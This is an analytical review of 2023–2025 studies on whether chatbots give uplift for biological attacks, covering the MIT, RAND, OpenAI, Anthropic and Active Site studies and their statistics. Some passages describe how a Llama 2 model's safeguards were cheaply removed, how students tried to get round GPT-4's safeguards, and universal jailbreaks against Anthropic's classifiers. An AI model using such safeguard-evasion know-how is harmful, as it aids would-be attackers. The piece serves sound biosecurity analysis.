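# How expert opinion on AI biorisk uplift shifted between 2023 and 2025

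## The warnings of 2023

Biorisk is the risk of large-scale harm from biological agents such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. The debate over chatbots concerns deliberate misuse of these agents. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, including scientific papers, and generate answers in ordinary language. A model that can tutor a biology student might also tutor a would-be attacker. But attackers already have the internet, so the dispute is about whether chatbots let more people carry out a large biological attack than could with the internet alone. Expert opinion leaned towards alarm in 2023, towards doubt in 2024 after the first controlled experiments, and towards precaution in 2025, when AI companies switched on stronger safeguards.

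### Uplift and the stages of an attack

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they already had, usually the internet. Suppose that people with a web browser get 40 per cent of the way through a planning exercise, and similar people with a browser and a chatbot get 45 per cent of the way. The uplift is five percentage points. Researchers couldn't calculate this without the first group's score, so a study of uplift needs an internet-only group, whose members may search the web but not use an AI model.

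Uplift can differ between the stages of an attack. An attacker first needs information (which agents are dangerous and how scientists obtain them), then a plan with the steps in a workable order, and then success in the laboratory. Laboratory work draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) includes in this everything from the quirks of a particular set-up to muscle memory. One of his examples is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its lead weapons scientist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant written protocols but still failed at a key step, most likely because he lacked such skill.

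The size of the uplift also affects what governments and companies should do. Restricting what AI models can do, will answer or may be released for helps only to the extent that the models provide uplift. Defensive measures make an attack harder or less harmful whatever AI can do, so someone who thinks the uplift is negligible can still favour them. Examples include disease surveillance, vaccines and DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check their customers' identities and orders.

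### An hour with chatbots at MIT

The best-known evidence of 2023 came from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asked non-scientists to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported the results in June. The exercise excluded anyone with graduate training in the sciences. The remaining participants formed three groups of three or four, each with one computer, one hour and a choice of chatbots. These included OpenAI's GPT-4 (with a cap of 25 questions), Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and several open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing the maker's safeguards.

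Together, the groups obtained the names of four candidate agents, an outline of how scientists produce such agents, links to published laboratory methods, and advice on finding materials and outside expertise. The chatbots seldom refused, and one group met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identify a pandemic agent, language models will put it within reach of many people, even those who have hardly or never worked in a laboratory.

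Soice and colleagues judged that none of the four agents was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process. They attributed this mostly to gaps in public knowledge about which agents would work, and expected biologists to fill those gaps eventually.

They also described the study as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". There were no detailed records or repeated prompts, and the data consisted of what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had heard experts discuss biorisk beforehand, so they started with some knowledge of the subject.

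The exercise had no comparison group that spent the same hour with only a search engine. The paper does not list this limitation, which later mattered most. The students could also search the web on their own devices, so the exercise could not isolate what the chatbots contributed. It showed that novices with chatbots can collect alarming information quickly, but it did not estimate uplift.

Two US senators nonetheless cited the paper when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to look into AI and biological weapons, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. Private demonstrations also spread alarm. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who conceived the classroom exercise, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a deadly pathogen and got accurate instructions. He packed the unassembled ingredients in a box of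 test tubes, and a colleague took it to a White House meeting, according to Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) names Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, as the man carrying such a box. Esvelt's demonstration is weak evidence about novices, because he knew what to ask and could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

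A second exercise, from an overlapping team at MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran into the same difficulty. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in biology, one to three hours with two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, the original and one with its safeguards removed. Most participants, as instructed, openly pretended to have murderous intentions. The original almost always refused to help, and the altered version nearly always tried to. No participant got everything needed, though one came very close. The researchers could get a complete set of answers in under an hour, but they knew which answers to ignore, while the participants lost a good deal of time to fabrications.

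This study also had no internet-only group. However, Gopal and colleagues were arguing about future models. They used the original Llama 2 to represent a well-guarded successor, and the altered version to represent that successor after its weights became public. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train the model. This finding needs no comparison group, since it shows only that safeguards on an open-weight model can be removed cheaply. A comparison group would still be needed to show whether the model then provides uplift.

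### Anthropic's study and the forecast built on it

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, raised a similar worry before a subcommittee of the US Senate. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps in using biology to do harm involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could fill in the harder steps, and found that the systems could fill in some, "incompletely and unreliably".

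Amodei then made a forecast from these observations, which he called a "straightforward extrapolation." He said that in two to three years, without guardrails, there would be a "substantial risk" of AI systems filling in all the missing pieces, which would give many more people the technical capability for a large attack. That put the danger between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In his spoken remarks, he said that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon, according to the Reuters story in TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

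The extrapolation relied on the pace of AI development, for which Amodei gave three growth rates. The number of chips that companies use to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates mean that the effective computing power used to train a model was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year, but Amodei did not publicly show how that growth translates into reliable biological advice. Even a model that supplied every missing piece of knowledge could leave its user unable to do the laboratory work.

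Outsiders could not check the observation either. Amodei described the findings at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. Anthropic withheld the details from its public account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), as highly sensitive. Experts had spent more than 150 hours red teaming, which means playing the attacker to test a system or estimate a risk. They found that expert-level answers were infrequent in most areas but frequent in others, and saw signs that larger models did better. In July 2023 Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker relative to internet access alone, and called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". This was a judgement, and the company listed a measured comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

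In December, Casagrande, whose firm, Gryphon Scientific, had done the red teaming, described more of the method to a Senate forum. His team had written several dozen questions covering the whole route to a weapon and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers vary between attempts (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. The team also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse.

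This comparison supports Amodei's forecast better than the chip figures do, because it tracks answers about biology. A model that is sometimes right is of limited use to a novice, who cannot tell which of ten answers is the good one. But if errors were falling as fast as the comparison suggested, that protection would not last. Casagrande noted that the red teaming did not settle whether the knowledge was enough to enable anybody, or whether a search engine or a library would have supplied it just as well.

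### RAND's preliminary report

Much depended on what "assist" meant, as two statements from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, illustrate. On 19 September, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that existing models could already assist non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics, including their implementation. Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND and gave this as his own opinion. Four weeks later, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a preliminary report by three other RAND researchers, was much more guarded.

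RAND's red teams had questioned language models in fictional attack scenarios and obtained text that could help plan an attack. But RAND told its newsletter readers that it "remains to be seen" whether existing models pose a threat beyond the harmful information already online. The models had given no explicit instructions for making a weapon, according to Longterm Wiki's summary in *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. The researchers did not disclose which models they had tested, as IET's *AIs could help plan biological attacks, research finds* pointed out, so outsiders could not repeat the work on the same systems.

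If Alstott meant only that AI can assist in the way an encyclopaedia does, his testimony is consistent with the October report, but a senator could easily have taken him to mean more.

### Objections and replies

Critics' first objection was that the information was already public. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in late 2023, Batalis noted that a beginner could learn the underlying biology without AI, through advanced school courses, student competitions, job training and online videos. Batalis acknowledged that a chatbot might save a novice the work of finding and combining sources, but found it unclear whether it improved on an internet search, or by how much.

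*Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), checked the citations on biological weapons in a policy paper about the dangers of releasing highly capable open-weight models. It tested whether the sources gave evidence that models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lack of information is what stops people from making weapons. No source passed. Anthropic's statements carried some weight, but they rested on data the public could not see, and much of the rest traced back to the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. 1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had funded most of the organisations in the citation chain. A commenter replied that it had also funded the institute behind a paper on the sceptical side.

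In answer to the first test, Gopal and colleagues claimed only that models make information easier to find and understand, not that it is otherwise unattainable. They argued that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". There is some historical support for this. By Sandbrink's account, al-Qaeda began its serious attempts at a biological weapon only after US officials had talked publicly about the risk of bioterrorism. The example is awkward, however, because what encouraged the group was a warning. 1a3orn replied that one could have written the same about search engines when they replaced a trip to the library, and that few people would have banned them for it. This is a better argument against a ban than against the claim that ease affects behavior. Greater ease may well matter, and a comparison with an internet-only group would measure how much.

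Others replied that some of the evidence was too dangerous to publish. A SecureBio employee commenting on 1a3orn's post wrote that people in the field based their views partly on information they could not share, but granted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. In the same thread, one of Gopal's co-authors acknowledged that some criticisms of their paper were justified.

The deeper doubt was whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes, argued in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) that each step takes different, highly trained specialists. She said a model cannot replicate their hands-on experience, which matters so much in biology because the raw material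 is fragile. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists similarly told Science|Business that the average person lacks laboratory know-how that takes several years to acquire.

Sandbrink had suggested that AI laboratory assistants might lower this barrier by fitting instructions to the user's equipment and diagnosing failed experiments. He left open whether instructions in words would be enough for people with little experience. The one observation Casagrande could offer was that a colleague with postdoctoral training on a dangerous virus had rated the models' troubleshooting advice as postdoctoral in level. But the colleague had judged only the text, and no novice had tried to follow the advice at a bench. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher whom Science|Business also interviewed, was worried about scientists with doctorates gaining access to fields outside their own, rather than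 high-school students. The objection that users lack laboratory skill is weaker for such scientists, but a classroom of non-scientists provides no evidence about them.

Some of the disagreement arose because people were talking about different generations of models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the risks of open models overstated, according to The Decoder's *Open source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds*, and Batalis assessed only the tools of autumn 2023. Amodei and the MIT researchers were mostly talking about future models. One commenter on 1a3orn's post objected that nobody serious thought current systems posed a significant biorisk, but about six weeks earlier Alstott had come close to telling the Senate that they did.

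There was much less disagreement about the need for an experiment comparing teams with and without a model. Anthropic wanted one, and Casagrande called the lack of a large enough comparison a major shortcoming of his own work. RAND, with Gryphon's help, was already running one in which similar teams planned an attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. Casagrande's early reading in December was that the model had significantly improved the operational side of the plans but left the science much the same. RAND (2024), which had the final results, reported no significant difference between the groups.

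## The experiments of 2024 that found little uplift

### RAND's comparison of attack plans

RAND published the full results of its experiment in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest). The experiment had 12 main red teams of three researchers each, divided among four scenarios. These featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. The teams were not made up of novices, as the suggested mix was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to language models.

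Four biology experts scored the science of the plans and four security experts scored the operations, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which penalises lopsided plans. A plan with 3 in each area gets 3 overall, but one with 5 for operations and 1 for biology gets only about 2.2, even though both plans have an ordinary average of 3.

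Plans by teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans by teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. The best of the 12 plans scored 5.11, below the 7 at which the "satisfactory" part of the scale began. Casagrande's early impression that the model had improved the operational side of the plans fitted only one of the two models. Teams with that model scored 0.88 points higher on operations than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14), while teams with the other scored 0.25 lower.

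The chat logs and interviews suggest some reasons why the models helped so little. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but its answers were piecemeal and needed checking. One team was pleased with the second model but wrote the worst of the 12 plans, so users' satisfaction may be a poor guide to how much a model helped them.

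### Why 12 teams could detect only a large effect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size. Power is low when there are few participants, or when their scores vary a lot for reasons unrelated to what is being tested. RAND's study had both problems. The four internet-only teams' scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, even though none of them used a model. This variation came partly from the scenarios and partly from the people. The lowest-scoring of these teams, for instance, spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

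Against that background, a gap of 0.22 points between two averages is very weak evidence of a real difference. Mouton and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect 0.22. Their published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The study therefore can't exclude a moderate benefit, but it is reasonable evidence against a dramatic one, because even a gain of 0.8 would leave the average plan at about 4.3, far short of 7.

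Low statistical power was still a problem in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that that year's laboratory trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing its core tasks.

RAND ran three extra teams on one of the scenarios, all with a language model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans were among the three worst of the 15. The third team was highly experienced with language models, and its plan scored 5.24, the best of all. The internet-only team in the same scenario scored 3.57.

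That gap is weak evidence of the uplift a skilled user can get, because no equally able team did the exercise without a model. After reading the chat logs and questioning the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature. The team had not relied on the model for its central tactics either. Experts probably also scored its plan more generously than the others. The team started and finished late, so only four experts marked its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion held for the other plans, whose scores fell by more than half a point on average afterward. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

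### OpenAI's study of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed on 31 January and tested 100 participants, each working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and the markers did not know who had used the model.

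With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the long answers language models write, since people often leave out details they have found. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster and did not rate the tasks as easier. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

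The experts gained more than the students, but the study cannot show whether this was because of their expertise or because they had an unrestricted model. They used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, which makes them imperfect stand-ins for novices.

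### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, though for accuracy this depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. But someone who runs ten independent tests for effects that do not exist has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40). The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so a p-value of 0.02 would no longer be significant.

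The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real effects harder to detect. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons, each with about 25 people on each side. If the correction covered all 50, the significance threshold was 0.001, and only a very large effect could have met it. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

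Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test. He thought the Bonferroni correction suits studies in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one stands out. But OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to a model makes people more accurate.

Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test. But OpenAI listed five measures without naming total accuracy as the main one, and choosing a test after seeing which one gives a significant result can also produce false alarms. Marcus proposes using a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers register in advance, which would address both problems.

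Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin tosses are independent, whereas the same 50 experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain the stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on all five. He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, at least four of the five high scores would still be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

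OpenAI had its own doubts about relying on statistical significance. It noted that many statistical methods aim to minimise false alarms, whereas in a test for danger a missed effect could be far more harmful. This makes a strict correction an odd choice for a study that OpenAI intended as a "tripwire". Even if the result had been significant, OpenAI would not have known whether an extra 0.88 points on a written answer would make an attack appreciably more likely.

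### How "no significant difference" became "no risk"

Much of the publicity left out these uncertainties. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the newsletter that announced the red-team results, said the findings suggested that the models then available "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. The news site DailyAI quoted a similar RAND headline and took it to mean that ChatGPT, which may not have been among the models tested, would not tell people anything they couldn't already Google. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise left out the uncertainties in OpenAI's study and called the additional risk "negligible". The headline of Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, was closer to the study's findings.

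A non-significant result cannot support a claim of no risk. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that an ordinary p-value can count against the assumption of no effect but never in its favour. Researchers who want to show that an effect is too small to matter need something like an equivalence test, in which they first decide on the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether the data rule out anything that large. If RAND had decided beforehand that a gain of half a point would be worrying, its data could not have ruled that out, because they are compatible with a gain of about 0.8. The data would have been reassuring if RAND had set the threshold at two points.

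Neither study set such a limit. OpenAI wrote that the field needed more research on how to choose one. In 2026 the question was still open enough for Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, to argue that controlled studies are difficult to interpret unless researchers specify the threshold in advance. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

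In March, Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested finding information, but nobody in either study had tried to make anything. This could hide uplift, because a model might help a person at the bench in ways that a written plan does not capture, or exaggerate it, because an improved plan might still fail in the laboratory.

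Walsh also objected that a single score doesn't show why people fail. Under OpenAI's marking scheme, participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. Two RAND plans could also get equally low scores for different reasons, and knowing those reasons might help people design defences. Walsh doubted that the results would generalise, partly because he thought OpenAI had used just one scenario. Its five tasks actually involved different agents and processes, but his concern still applies to other models, since OpenAI tested only GPT-4.

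RAND's researchers were more cautious than the headlines about their report. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They had not tested models without safeguards. Nor had they measured how far the models were from being useful, so a model close to being useful could have produced the same null result as one far from it. The study therefore could not refute Amodei's forecast, which was about the models of 2025 and 2026. At the end of 2025, two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the models of that time did increase the risk.

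### The sceptical case at its strongest

Sceptics had a good case in 2024, even on a correct reading of the p-values. The people warning of uplift had to show that it existed, and two controlled studies had failed to show it clearly. RAND's researchers found that the worrying answers they got from models generally mirrored what was already online, and OpenAI's found more dangerous material online than they had expected. Yet of the 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years in a database cited by Mouton and colleagues, only 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Because information was easy to find and attacks were rare, OpenAI inferred that the main obstacle was more likely to be something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or the expertise to use one.

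In their December 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues asked whether anyone had a sound account of how AI would increase biorisk and a robust method of testing it. The researchers came from universities, research institutes, and two companies that make language models, Cohere and Mistral. They found both the account and the method lacking, and concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access alone.

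The evidence on chatbots in Peppin and colleagues' main table came from four studies: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND study, the OpenAI study and Anthropic's tests of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without giving full details. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four, so the studies were not fully independent. Peppin and colleagues stated that every study that used internet access as a comparison had found a non-significant increase. This overstates the evidence, since their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model.

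Peppin and colleagues argued mainly that information helps mostly in the early stages of an attack. They knew of no experiment that linked better access to information with success at the later stages. They were also doubtful about specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, which still performed unreliably, required skilled users, and depended on expensive, scarce data.

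The review also noted OpenAI's report that its newer o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still judged the risk to be limited, because the model gave experts no new knowledge and non-experts would lack the hands-on skills. By then the sceptical case relied less on the claim that chatbots had nothing useful to add, and more on the difficulty of laboratory work. Later evidence shifted it further towards laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found substantial uplift for novices on biology tasks done at a computer, and novices with models outperformed experts on several of the tests.

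Peppin and colleagues wanted future studies to examine the whole route to an attack, including materials, skills and laboratory access, and not just what a model knows about biology. They also wanted researchers to focus on models built or trained for biology instead of all general-purpose models, which is in tension with the finding about o1, a general-purpose model. They advised policymakers to work from precise accounts of how a model would contribute to physical harm, and to have those accounts tested with proper controls under realistic conditions. They regarded an AI-driven increase in biorisk as a future risk and not an immediate threat, but warned that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility.

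Researchers can give novices harmless laboratory work that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, and compare those who have an AI model with those who have only the internet. They cannot test the whole process, because it would be unethical to have volunteers make and release a weapon.

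## Stronger safeguards in 2025 and the laboratory trial that followed

### Models overtake virologists on a written test

RAND and OpenAI had tested 2023 models, and newer models soon did much better on biology tests. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the science, described large-scale risks as "increasingly hard to rule out" in near-future models.

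The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published that spring, made the point more concrete. Its questions ask how to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, often with an image, and SecureBio wrote them so that nobody could simply look up the answers. To get a question right, a person or model must pick out every true statement in a list and no false ones. Expert virologists could use the internet, but not AI models or colleagues, and averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists, a result that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites as a reason to study novices directly. (The 94 per cent is o3's rank among the experts, and its share of correct answers was far lower.)

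The result weakened one version of the argument about tacit knowledge, because o3 could evidently supply a good deal of the practical know-how that virologists can put into words but that never gets into textbooks. The test does not cover manual skill. It also presents each problem in an expert's terms, whereas a novice may not know which details to report.

By late 2026, it had become common for models to beat the experts. All the models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent on SecureBio's related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert.

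### Why Anthropic switched on ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, its stronger set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a planning trial that was part of the evidence for this decision. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

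The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much, and the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent. Every participant's plan still had critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3, which was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Within those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). Those are extremes, but they show that the trial gave only a rough estimate of the ratio.

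Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology exercises that models completed alone, and Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 a sign that a model needed ASL-3. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's red team thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of an attack, but also that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

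Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or use such weapons. The company applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it could not "clearly rule out" this risk, not because it had concluded that the model had reached the threshold. It called the decision precautionary and provisional. It could rule the risk out for Sonnet 4, which it released under its ordinary protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company acted before it was sure because it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them and expected to improve them through use. The company also reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

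In 2024 many people took an inconclusive result as a sign that there was little to worry about, whereas under Anthropic's rule it was enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Part of the shift from doubt to precaution came from this change of rule and would have happened even if nobody had revised their estimate of the danger. But the models had changed too. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

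The most visible part of ASL-3 was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, because an attacker would need help repeatedly over a long project. These are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. Anthropic offered rewards to people who reported such jailbreaks and tightened security around the model's files.

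OpenAI took a similar course. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching High capability in biology, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI later said it had also set out plans for more testing and for work with outside experts. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. This was the first release OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, also as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

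### Doubts about the companies' tests

Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biorisk tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They found no published biorisk testing from four of the companies: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic had described ten tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for o3 and its smaller companion model.

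Ho and Berg thought the public question-and-answer tests were informative mainly when models failed them. A low score suggests that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because real projects involve complications that the questions leave out. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the best of these tests, but still would not infer uplift from it.

The problem with the companies' private tests was that outsiders knew too little about them. Ho and Berg pointed out that if the internet-only score is 25 per cent, a fivefold improvement, Anthropic's upper threshold, would be 125 per cent. No group could have reached that unless the marking scheme allowed scores above 100. They accepted that some details were too dangerous to publish, but doubted that the range of possible scores was one of them. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little,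 since a worrying result delays a release.

None of the tests measured physical skill or access to a laboratory, so they did not address the most sceptical critics' objections. Ho and Berg nonetheless concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The tests were poor evidence that amateurs could make weapons with a model's help, but they made the danger plausible, which is enough to justify a precaution.

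### RAND's second paper and the argument over tacit knowledge

On 31 December 2025, RAND published a paper in which Brent and McKelvey argued that tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than safety assessments assumed, and that relying on it created a false sense of security. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these examples they identified the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argued that language models can describe them. They then questioned three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

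Brent and McKelvey had not worked on RAND's 2024 study, and they tested newer models and asked a different question, so their conclusion does not amount to RAND reversing its earlier finding. The 2024 study, by Mouton and colleagues, compared plans written with and without a model. Brent and McKelvey had no internet-only group, so their conversations with the models do not measure uplift, and no novice tried to follow the models' instructions.

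The bomb-maker's case suggests that a motivated person can master difficult laboratory work without an expert present, which is evidence against the tacit-knowledge barrier. But he did so years before today's chatbots existed, so his case is weak evidence about uplift from AI. Chemistry may also be more forgiving than biology, where the raw material is fragile, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2023.

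Scientists at SecureBio have since sided with Brent and McKelvey. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. This is informed opinion, but an experiment had already tested how quickly novices pick up such skills.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

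Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the experiment from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

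Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols and no technical help. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

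Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759), and two more successes would have put the model group ahead. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without, but the tasks were much harder than it expected.

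The model group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group (P = 0.059), and the model group did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

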